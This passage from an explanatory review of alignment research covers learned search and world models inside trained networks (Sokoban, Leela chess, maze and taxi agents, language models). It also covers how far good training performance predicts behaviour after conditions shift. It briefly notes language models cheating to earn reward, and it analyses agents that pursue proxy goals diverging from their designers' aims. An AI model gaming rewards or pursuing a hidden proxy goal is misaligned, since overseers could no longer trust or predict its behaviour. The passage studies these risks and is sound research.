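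Ruthenis's argument is a reason to question both expectations. If goal-directed predictors are simpler than their rivals, they could be common from the start, or training could favour them without rewarding their effects on the world. The bound would still hold, but it might be too loose to be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an optimizer hidden in the network's weights remains a concern, but reply that it would have to sustain a coordinated pattern of false predictions to do harm. Because the bound concerns harm, a low bound also wouldn't mean that search was unlikely. A predictor that searched internally and reported its findings honestly wouldn't count as dangerous.

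### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

In March 2026, the essay *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* proposed that a single pass through a language model involves little or no search. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would be almost uncontrollable optimizers, but thought that the actual systems didn't behave that way. The proposed explanation is that a language model contains an enormous number of small circuits, packed into the same weights. Each circuit performs only a limited number of steps in sequence, and a fast, shallow process selects which circuits to use. Some circuits can use the outputs of others as inputs.

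The author's evidence is mostly an impression of how the models behaved. They often tried one strategy after another, and seldom used the details of a failure to make a complicated new plan. Their misconduct, such as cheating to earn reward, looked opportunistic. This is weak evidence against planning, because a planner with an inaccurate model or a poor memory might behave the same way. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes the related claim that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. That doesn't rule out planning either, since a planner also fails where its learned model is wrong.

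If the shallow-circuit picture is right, language models belong in the second row of the table at the start of this section. The theorem is compatible with this, as it is with a lookup table.

Several commenters objected that shallow parts can make up a deep process. Logic gates are the shallowest possible circuits, and engineers can combine them into any program. The essay treats each output word as a bottleneck, because one word conveys only about ten bits to the next step. But a language model can also use its internal states from earlier words, which carry far more information. A decision made in an early layer at one word is available to later layers at all the words that follow.

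Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer can perform many more steps in sequence, and the essay's author admits to not having worked out what this changes. Such a model could propose a plan, criticize it and then choose a better one, even if no single step involved a search. The search would then take place partly in the text. The goal might also be partly in the text, in which case someone could replace it by editing what the model had written.

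## What has been found inside trained networks?

Experiments can partly answer whether a network plans and toward what goal. Researchers have looked inside several game-playing and route-finding networks and tested separately whether a network has a world model, whether it uses that model to search, and whether it has a goal representation that someone can change.

When a network processes an input, it computes a long list of numbers called its *activations*. In most of these experiments, researchers first train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads some fact from the activations, such as where a box will go next. The network might not use that information, so they then edit the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

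### Plans in a box-pushing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network called DRC that plays the game very well. Its training was model-free, meaning the engineers supplied rewards but no model of the game or planning procedure. The network has a memory, and it solves more levels if experimenters make it wait before its first move.

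Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Across the whole board, the probes' outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some levels a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. When the experimenters held the agent still for five steps, the routes predicted its later actions better.

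To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

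| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random pattern | Box takes the long route | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns varied widely in their effects, so the clearest contrast is for boxes at layer 3. The edits show that the network acts on its plans, but not that its goal can be changed, because in every successful case the agent still put all the boxes on targets.

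A network can have a plan without searching for it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as comparing several such plans. They could read box movements from the network up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. On hard levels, their edits to a box's planned direction changed the next action as intended 49.3% of the time, and at least one alternative direction worked in 82.5% of cases. But they found no representation of how good each plan was, and the benefit of extra thinking time didn't track the number of positions a standard search algorithm would examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

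An overlapping team (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) came to a different view by reading the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they found that the network stores its plan in grids of activations, with one number for each square of the board. Each grid stands for a direction, and a high number means that a box on that square will go that way. The weights extend a path one square at a time from both ends. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

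Deleting the stored contents of the 59 grids that hold paths reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, and deleting those of the 37 other grids reduced it by 10.5%. Deleting the contents of a random 37 of the path grids reduced it by 41.3%. Edits to the grids for box and agent movement changed the next action as intended in 88.1% of cases. The team found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained independently.

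This is good evidence for the first two properties. The weights encode which square a move leads to and which moves a wall blocks, so the network contains part of a transition model. It uses this to build, reject and choose between routes. The network trained only on 10×10 boards, but the same mechanism solved a 40×40 level after the team multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

The 2025 paper concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, in the sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The evidence that it searches is strong, but whether it has an objective of the relevant kind is more debatable. The training reward falls by 0.1 with every step, yet the path grids don't record how long a route is. The network usually chooses shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the team used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The paper treats the numbers in the grids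 as a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the reward. But the preference for targets comes from weights that start paths at target squares, and none of the reported edits gave the same machinery a different aim, such as keeping boxes off the targets, so there is less evidence that the goal can be replaced.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. The network picks a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

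They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly so that the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered board. This had an unusually large effect for the square where the player's second move would land. In one of the middle layers, it reduced the odds of the right first move by enough, on average, to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most influential of the ordinary squares would have taken it down to only about 37%. A probe could also identify the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

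The experiments also suggest that the network has a usable model of the rules. Some of its components pass information between squares in patterns that match the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. Jenner and colleagues blocked these components from carrying information out of the second move's landing square, to stop the network from computing what the piece would do from there. In 60% of puzzles, this cut the odds the network gave the best move by at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18%.

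Search requires comparing several lines of play, not just looking ahead along one, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network does this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested it with 609 puzzles that have an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of the player's fourth move, although a probe could read it only poorly. Which components mattered varied greatly with the type of position, so it is too early to conclude that the network uses the same search routine in every position.

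Leela's look-ahead is less surprising than the Sokoban network's because Leela learned to match the results of an explicit search program, while the Sokoban network learned from rewards alone.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that Leela doesn't always play the winning move it finds. They calculated which move the network would pick if its computation stopped at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead had worked. Most of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and the late layers had shifted toward safer moves. Editing the activations to weaken this preference for safety recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

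The training objective didn't cause the caution. Sandmann and colleagues tested these puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training targets, and on average it put 93.1% of its weight on the right move. Leela also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose.

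This complicates Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that a mesa-optimizer will keep pursuing its objective in new conditions. In Leela, look-ahead is only one influence on the move, and heuristics that suit ordinary games can outweigh it in unusual positions. An engineer who had found the search and correctly identified its purpose would still have predicted the wrong move in these puzzles.

### A destination that researchers could partly move

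The most direct attempt to edit a goal used a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes split, predict which it will do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

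About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 grids of activations track where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues chose a location in the maze and set the corresponding activation in one of these grids to a high value. This changed only one of 32,768 activations, yet the agent often went to the chosen location and ignored the real cheese.

The edits only partly controlled the agent. Mini and colleagues measured the typical probability per step that it would follow the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, although it might still arrive after some wandering. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers hadn't found.

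Mini and colleagues describe what they found as retargetable goal representations, but their edit might be closer to changing a belief. If someone tells the fetching robot that the mug is in the basement, it will go there, though its goal is still to fetch the mug. Another of their experiments fits this reading. When they subtracted from the activations the difference that the presence of cheese makes, the network often behaved as if it could not see the cheese. A clearer test of a replaceable goal would make the network seek a different kind of object while it still registered correctly where the cheese was. The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) would suit such a test, because they contain goals of various colours and shapes, sometimes alongside a distractor.

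The maze experiments provide some evidence of an editable target, but they don't show that the network searches. It might simply turn toward wherever the cheese signal is strongest, as Demski's mesa-controllers could.

Failed edits are harder to interpret than successful ones, because the researcher may have edited the wrong thing. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) examines networks in which earlier attempts to edit the internal map had failed. Those attempts probably failed because the direction a probe had picked out also affected another feature.

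### Good routes and an incoherent map

Some networks perform well even though the model that researchers recover from them is badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan. The networks had to predict each turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Their turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and some versions usually found the shortest route. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Performance broke down when the researchers forced the networks to take detours.

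A high rate of legal moves does not by itself show that a network tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into any of seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, and different continuations after routes to different intersections.

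These results don't refute the claim that capable agents must contain world models, because the networks don't meet the premises of the 2025 theorem. A request to reach one intersection is a goal with a single sub-goal, and for such goals the theorem's error bound is too loose to rule anything out. The theorem also requires near-optimal success on every goal in its set, which is much more than making legal turns. It implies that if the map recovered by its procedure is wrong by more than the bound allows, the agent must fall short of near-optimal success on at least one of the goals, and the networks' failures on detours are consistent with this.

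The networks may also have learned a better map than their behaviour suggested. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the version trained on random journeys. From its activations, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and the representation of an intersection gave exactly the right set of legal moves in 99.4% of cases. To test whether the map included streets, they inserted the representation of one intersection, supplied a move and recorded which other intersection's representation became more active. It was that of the correct neighbour for 76.6% of streets.

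Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to the network losing track of its position. The network represents thousands of intersections using a small set of overlapping patterns. On journeys much longer than those in training, the signal for the current position weakens and a similar pattern can override it. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, the network made far fewer illegal moves. Vafa's reconstruction had therefore mixed the network's good map with its errors in tracking position. The theorem's procedure also relies on behaviour, so it could have the same problem with an agent that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

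The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. When they fixed the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi kept to that direction over the next 12 moves, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the moves stayed legal but the taxi seldom reached distant destinations. So the network has a map and a target direction that someone can change, but the mechanisms they describe don't include comparing routes. The network favours legal moves that point toward the goal, much as Demski's missile steers without searching. The compass takes its direction from the requested destination, so it doesn't show that the network has a goal of its own.

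In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. They got a different formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

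This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem either, because the network is a predictor, not an agent that pursues goals. It also accurately predicts what happens next, which is all the theorem requires of a world model. No necessity theorem guarantees that an agent has a compact explanation, like Newton's law, that also answers other questions. This weakens the argument that a planner takes little more to develop once an agent has a model, because very accurate predictions on one task needn't be reusable even for a closely related one.

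What a network learns depends heavily on the variety of its training. The taxi and board-game networks trained on random choices formed more accurate world models than the others. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so the data cover everything that can happen. The theorems' requirement that an agent be competent at many different goals plays a similar role.

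### Plans and goals in language models

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, words that could complete the rhyme were already active inside it, and editing them changed how the line ended. The model was looking ahead to a target that could be edited, but the target lasted for only one line of verse. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that such explanations of language models hold only for the prompts studied, whereas an account based on a network's weights applies to every input.

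Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so their search is visible in the text without looking inside the network. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to Leela's full engine, with the language model suggesting steps in a search through possible chains of thought. Training then rewards the chains that reach correct answers, which makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. There is no longer any doubt that these systems search, in addition to having a model.

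It is much less clear whether trained networks have a stable internal objective. Suppose a reasoning model controls the fetching robot, and someone asks for coffee from the third floor. The model writes down two routes and chooses the lift because the coffee might spill on the stairs. The goal of delivering the coffee came from the request, but nobody asked the model to avoid spills. That standard came from its training. If the model has lasting objectives of its own, they are more likely to show up in such standards than in the stated goal.

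One written plan can't show whether a model has a stable objective, because a model that had only learned how sensible people write plans would produce the same text. Better evidence would be that the model applied the same standard across thousands of differently worded tasks, and that editing one internal representation changed its choices in all of them without making it less competent. A standard that changed with the wording would be evidence against a stable objective.

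Researchers would also have to check that the written reasoning determines what the model does. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the right answer can be read from the middle layers, but the later layers override it because the prompt contains false examples or because the model tends to agree with the user. A goal stated in a written plan might be overridden in the same way.

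Leela's network learned to look ahead by imitating the results of an external search. Reasoning models that train on their own successful chains of thought are in a similar position, which suggests that their written search could gradually move inside the network. But Leela always trained for the same objective, winning at chess, while a reasoning model trains on many tasks, each with its goal in the prompt. If such a model does learn to search internally, the simplest version would also take its goal from the prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason are internally optimizing for a goal.

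## What does near-optimal performance in training tell us about behaviour elsewhere?

Examining the internals of modern networks has not settled whether they have stable goals. Training records are much easier to obtain, and a near-perfect record is often the best evidence engineers have when they move a system into new conditions. How well it predicts the system's behaviour there depends on what low regret in training leaves undetermined.

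### What low regret leaves open

Regret measures performance on particular goals in a particular environment, so it doesn't capture all of an agent's behaviour even when both stay the same. For example, it may not reflect whether a delivery robot knows about a rare event, such as its push breaking the glass in the stockroom door one time in fifty. An office that needs 500 deliveries through that door should expect about ten broken panes, but the robot's record may not show whether it will take another route.

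A low average also depends on how often each task comes up. Suppose the robot's average regret in training is 0.002, and one request in a thousand is for something on a high shelf. The robot could fail all of those requests and add only 0.001 to the average. If half the requests in the next building are for things on high shelves, its average regret there could be about 0.5. In general, average regret can grow by up to the largest factor by which any kind of request becomes more common. Here that factor is 500, and 500 × 0.002 is 1, the maximum regret, so the training average puts no useful limit on regret in the next building.

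No such factor exists for requests that never came up in training, which is Nayebi's point about distinctions that an agent's goals never test. Nayebi also has to exclude sets of tests in which the same answer is nearly always right, because an agent that always gave that answer would have low regret without knowing anything else. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* shows how easily training can leave a goal untested. Each training environment contained a single goal object, while the evaluation used 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Training had never rewarded a choice between two objects, so the training objective doesn't constrain which one an agent will approach when both are present.

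Low regret also doesn't determine how an agent achieves its goal. With a failure rate of 0.1, the robot may use any route whose chance of success is at least 90% of the best route's. If one such route goes through the lobby and another through the middle of a meeting, the robot can take either and still meet the condition.

Finally, both the 2025 theorem and Nayebi's results assume that the environment's transition probabilities stay the same. A robot that is optimal on dry floors may have no information about waxed ones.

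Using the recovered world model to predict how the agent would fare at a new goal might fill some of these gaps, but small errors in the model can add up. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting error. If an agent can earn up to 1 point at each of 10 steps, and the model misplaces up to 0.05 of the probability each time it predicts the next state, then by this bound the predicted difference between two policies could be wrong by up to 4.5 points. The paper also shows that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions. When the actions are nearly tied in total reward, such a reversal barely lowers the agent's performance on its stated objective, but an observer using the model to predict which action the agent would take would still be wrong.

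### Competence in pieces

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that we shouldn't expect near-optimal performance on every goal. It proves that if a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is a deep enough goal on which the policy's failure rate is higher. Intuitively, small handicaps compound. A robot with 99% of the best possible chance of completing each sub-goal has only about 5% of the best possible chance of completing 300 in a row.

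They therefore test what an agent knows about one transition at a time. For the stockroom door, an auditor would offer the robot a choice between exactly r openings in n pushes and exactly r + 1 openings, for each value of r. If the robot's failure rate on these requests is at most δ, and δ is below one half, its choices yield an estimate of the door's probability P with an error of at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

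With 25 pushes, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, this is about 0.055, roughly half the error that the original 2025 bound allows. To check that the robot passes, the auditor must already know P or have a good estimate of it, so the method can show where an agent's knowledge is reliable but not how an unfamiliar environment works.

In one experiment, Lu and colleagues had an agent plan routes through a maze of 625 cells using a model built from random exploration. They put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and a sheet of paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by near-optimal routes, but when told to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The maze and the planning method were the same for both tasks, so an observer who had watched only the first would have had no warning that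 the agent would fail at the second.

Lu and colleagues warn that inferring the rest of an agent's model from dynamics that would make its choices sensible can produce a model that fits the policy but not the world. If an agent does badly on every goal in some set, any model in which the same policy looks competent on those goals must be wrong about at least one transition, and they give a lower bound on that error. For example, the choices of the faulty robot that counts failed pushes as openings suit a door that opens seven times in ten instead of three. For its ten-push requests, the lower bound is only about 0.01, while the actual error is 0.4.

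The proof assumes that there is some model of the environment in which the agent does well, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, a robot that is asked only to step left and steps right fails in every possible environment. But when such a model does exist, we can't tell from the agent's choices alone that the model is false.

### Robustness as a premise

The 2024 theorem about changed environments connects robustness with causal knowledge, but it does not guarantee that an agent that did well in training will do well in new conditions. The theorem applies to agents that already perform well across many changed environments, so good performance in training alone is not enough to show that an agent has learned a causal model.

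Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't show that an agent with near-optimal performance in training has learned a causal model. The theorem requires low regret after a large set of shifts, including shifts in variables that the agent can't observe, and good performance in one environment doesn't meet that requirement. Anyone who could show that an agent met it would already know how well the agent copes with those shifts, and wouldn't need the theorem to predict it.

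The paper's example is a doctor who transfers to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures certain diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to assess patients' risks without first making random decisions to see what happens. If the doctor does this well, and would do equally well after all the other changes the theorem covers, then the doctor must know how the relevant treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another. An excellent record in the first ward doesn't imply that the doctor knows this or would do well after such changes.

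The second inference is also weaker than it looks, because an agent can have a model from which one could work out a good policy and still not adopt that policy. The theorem assumes low regret under a fixed, known utility, which excludes agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. For example, a robot that responded to every change in the building by efficiently carrying mugs to the front desk would have high regret whenever the requester was somewhere else, so it wouldn't meet this assumption.

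The theorem is more useful for showing what training cannot guarantee. The robot that guesses from the lights whether offices are occupied doesn't know whether people's presence affects the lights or the other way round. If nothing in its training data favours one explanation, no learning method can guarantee good guesses after every change to the lights. More observations may help. If a public holiday empties the offices and fewer lights are on, then people's presence must affect the lights. Richens and Everitt similarly note that training on many environments rewards an agent for having a causal model, but the agent still can't learn the model if the training data don't determine it.

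### Which decisions can an observer rule out?

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer who has watched an agent in training can predict what it will do after conditions change. The observer usually can't identify a single decision in advance, so the paper focuses on which decisions the observer can rule out.

The agent in their framework sees some context, makes one decision and receives a utility between 0 and 1. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model. This world model is a *structural causal model*, in which each variable is a function of its causes and of hidden random factors. Bellot and colleagues require only that the agent's behaviour fit this description, and don't claim that the agent contains such a model as a component. A bear, for example, hibernates as if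 it believed that cold weather makes food scarce.

The observer knows how often each outcome follows each possible decision in training, and what utility it brings. The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, but assumes that the agent is *grounded*. An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows each decision there. This assumption is strong, but reasonable for an agent that has practised there for long enough.

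The *preference gap* between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, calculated from the agent's model for the new conditions. It ranges from −1 to 1. If the gap is positive in every model that fits the observer's data, the observer can conclude that the agent will not choose the second decision. If the gap is positive in some of these models and negative in others, the observer can't tell which decision the agent prefers.

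The first theorem covers shifts that fix a variable at a known value. Suppose 80% of the patients at a clinic have high blood pressure, and doctors are about to give everyone a second drug that makes it high. The training record still applies to the 80%, since nothing relevant changes for them, but it contains no evidence about what will happen to the other 20% at high pressure. A pessimistic estimate of a treatment's success counts all of that 20% as failures, and an optimistic estimate counts them all as successes.

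By the theorem, an observer can rule out a decision if and only if its optimistic estimate is below the pessimistic estimate of some alternative. (When the agent sees some context first, both estimates need adjusting for how common that context might become.) Suppose patients with high blood pressure who recover make up 70% of everyone on drug B and 10% of everyone on drug A. After the shift, drug B's success rate will be at least 0.7, and drug A's will be at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The preference gap is therefore at least 0.4, so an agent that maximizes recoveries will not choose drug A.

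The "only if" half of the theorem limits prediction. When the estimates overlap, Bellot and colleagues can construct two world models that fit everything the observer has seen but give opposite rankings of the decisions, so better analysis of the same data could not remove the ambiguity.

The formula also implies that an observer can rule something out only if the value imposed by the shift was already common in training. If the decision doesn't influence the variable, more than half of the training cases must have had that value, because anything could happen in the rest. For conditions that never occurred in training, the preference gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

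### Two models of the same patients

The main example in the paper has less favourable numbers. A medical AI chooses between two drugs, A and B, and tries to maximize the share of patients who recover. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in hidden ways such as fitness. Types 1 and 4 have high blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly what each drug does in training.

Doctors now plan to use the AI for people who take another drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at the high value. The table gives two causal models the AI might have. The two training columns are the same for both models, and the last four columns give each model's predictions after the change.

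| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | A cures, in training | B cures, in training | A cures, model 1 | B cures, model 1 | A cures, model 2 | B cures, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | not high | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | not high | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | high | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | not high | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
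| Share cured | | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |

In training, drug B is better under either model, so the AI prescribes it and incurs no regret. After the change, an AI with model 1 will keep prescribing drug B, while an AI with model 2 will switch to drug A. The models have to match on types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already high, but they differ on types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has ever seen with high blood pressure.

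In training, drug B cured all the patients with high blood pressure and drug A cured only half. But drug B may not be the better choice for patients whose blood pressure a drug has raised, since they may differ in other ways from patients whose blood pressure is naturally high. A model that treats the two groups alike has added a causal assumption to the data.

The limits on the preference gap come from the same table. In the worst case for drug B, it cures only types 1 and 4, while drug A cures type 4 and all three uncertain types, so the gap for B over A is 0.4 − 0.8, or −0.4. In the worst case for drug A, it cures only type 4 while drug B cures everyone, so the gap for A over B is 0.2 − 1, or −0.8. Since both limits are negative, the observer can't rule out either drug. The data exclude the most extreme possibility, a gap of −1, but that isn't enough to predict the decision.

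If model 1 is true and the AI has model 2, it will prescribe drug A and cure 20% of patients when it could have cured 80%. That is 75% short of the best possible result, even though the AI had zero regret in training, made exact predictions about training, and has the goal its designers intended. It falls short because the two models make the same predictions in training but different ones afterwards.

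### When nobody knows what the shift will do

In the medical example, the observer at least knows that everyone's blood pressure will be high. Often people know only that something about a variable will differ, as when a hospital in another region has a different mix of patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns which variables will change but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision in any context. The preference gap can take any value from −1 to 1, whatever the training data were.

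In the clinic example, the AI might interpret the warning to mean that every patient's blood pressure will be the opposite of what it was before. The training data included no patients with the opposite blood pressure, so a model can fit the data perfectly and predict that drug A will then cure everyone and drug B no one. Another model can fit equally well and predict the reverse.

Partial information about the new conditions can restore some predictability. In another version of the example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in training. Everyone knows the new rate, but not why it is higher or what else the cause affects. For patients with high blood pressure, the lower limits on the gap are −0.55 for B over A and −1 for A over B, so the observer still can't exclude either drug. These limits are not exact, and the AI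 might be somewhat more predictable than this.

### An agent that pursues a proxy

So far the observer has known what the agent is trying to maximize. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption in a case they call *approximate inner alignment*, citing *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Suppose the medical AI has formed its own measure of health and maximizes that instead of the biomarker its designers track. The observer can't see this measure. But in training, when the biomarker indicates recovery, the AI's measure does too at least 90% of the time, for either drug and any blood pressure.

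Under this assumption, the lower limits on the preference gap fall from −0.4 to −0.64 for B over A, and from −0.8 to −0.82 for A over B. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, both limits fall to −1, and the training record gives no information about what the AI will do.

Most of the change from −0.4 to −0.64 arises because the assumption covers only patients who recover according to the biomarker, so the AI might count any of the others as successes too. Even without the 10% disagreement about recoveries, the limit would be −0.6. If the observer could also assume that the AI counts at most a tenth of the unrecovered patients as recovered, the limit would be −0.46. Predicting the behaviour of an agent with a proxy goal therefore depends on what it values among the outcomes its designers regard as failures, as well as on whether it values the successes.

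The observer doesn't need to know how the proxy and the biomarker are related after the shift, because the estimates already allow any result for patients whose conditions change, including a complete divergence between the two measures. This makes the method safe, but it also means that agreement in training may tell us very little. For the fetching robot, "take it to the requester" and "take it to the front desk" agreed in every training case, but no requester was ever upstairs. If a shift puts all of them upstairs, no training case applies and the gap could be anything from −1 to 1. Even a robot with the right goal might head for the desk if its model predicted that people who ask for things always come down to collect them.

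Friedl and colleagues object that these results treat the agent's utility as given and fixed, although an agent may acquire a goal that matches the training objective only during training. They are right about the main theorems. The proxy example partly answers the objection because it allows for such a goal. But its predictions weaken as the assumed link weakens, and disappear without it, which also supports the objection.

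### The goal is still an assumption

Every version of the framework assumes that the agent has a goal, even if that goal is a proxy. It models the agent as having some utility and choosing the decision that its world model ranks highest. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that some systems may not be rational or consistent enough to fit this description. None of their results shows that a trained system has a utility of any kind.

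The predictions depend on the assumption that the agent maximizes something. In the clinic where 80% of patients had high blood pressure, the observer could rule out drug A. But a policy made up of habits might include prescribing drug A whenever a chart lists an unfamiliar second drug. No chart did in training, so this policy could have the same record as a careful maximizer, yet it would prescribe drug A to everyone after the shift. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only agents that maximize something.

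The framework can still provide some evidence against a goal. If an agent makes a decision that the theorem excludes, at least one assumption must be false. The agent may have had a wrong model of training, it may have a different goal, or it may not be maximizing anything. Avoiding the excluded decisions is much weaker evidence for a goal, because a policy made of habits could avoid them too.

A weaker assumption than perfect maximization is that the agent may ignore differences in expected utility smaller than some threshold. An observer can then rule out a decision only if the preference gap is certain to exceed that threshold. At the 80% clinic, where the gap is at least 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 would leave both drugs possible. Bellot and colleagues also mention agents trained never to take harmful actions, whatever the expected benefit. Predicting what those agents do would require different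 rules.

Even if we know an agent's goal, we may not be able to tell from its behaviour what it believes about its own decisions. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI regards a decision as fair to a person, in the sense that the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. They prove that behaviour barely constrains this belief. Perfect fairness is consistent with any training record, so an observer can never conclude that the AI intends to be unfair. But the range of possible beliefs is so wide that the observer can't conclude that the AI is close to fair either.

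Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. In the medical example, drug B cures 60% of training patients and drug A cures 40%, so only drug B would cure at least 20% of them. A grounded AI must therefore believe that giving everyone drug A instead of drug B would leave at least 20% worse off. This bound is possible because the observer has data on both drugs, whereas nobody observes the same person as a member of two groups.

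### Assumptions that narrow the range

Training in several environments helps if they cover part of the coming change. Suppose a shift will give every patient both high blood pressure and a salty diet. Only 40% of patients at the original clinic had both, which is too few to exclude anything. But if the agent also trained at a clinic where everyone ate a salty diet and 80% had high blood pressure, the observer can use that clinic's records, 80% of which already match the new conditions. Bellot and colleagues prove that combining environments in this way never makes the bounds looser than those from the original environment alone.

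Knowledge of the causal structure can help even more. If nothing apart from the drugs affected both blood pressure and recovery, patients with naturally high blood pressure would be a fair guide to everyone else. Drug B cured all of them and drug A cured half, so the gap for B over A would be exactly 0.5 and the observer could predict the decision. The paper makes the weaker assumption that nothing else affects both among patients who are alike in some other observed respect. That makes the bounds tighter but generally not exact, because the shift may change how common each kind of patient is. The prediction holds only if the agent shares the assumption. The assumption is false in both model 1 and model 2, so an observer who relied on it would wrongly expect an AI with model 2 to prescribe drug B.

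Errors in the agent's model of training widen the range again. When Bellot and colleagues sampled models with up to 0.1 of the probability in the wrong place, the lower limits fell to −0.55 and −0.88. By their formula, the exact worst cases are −0.6 and −0.9.

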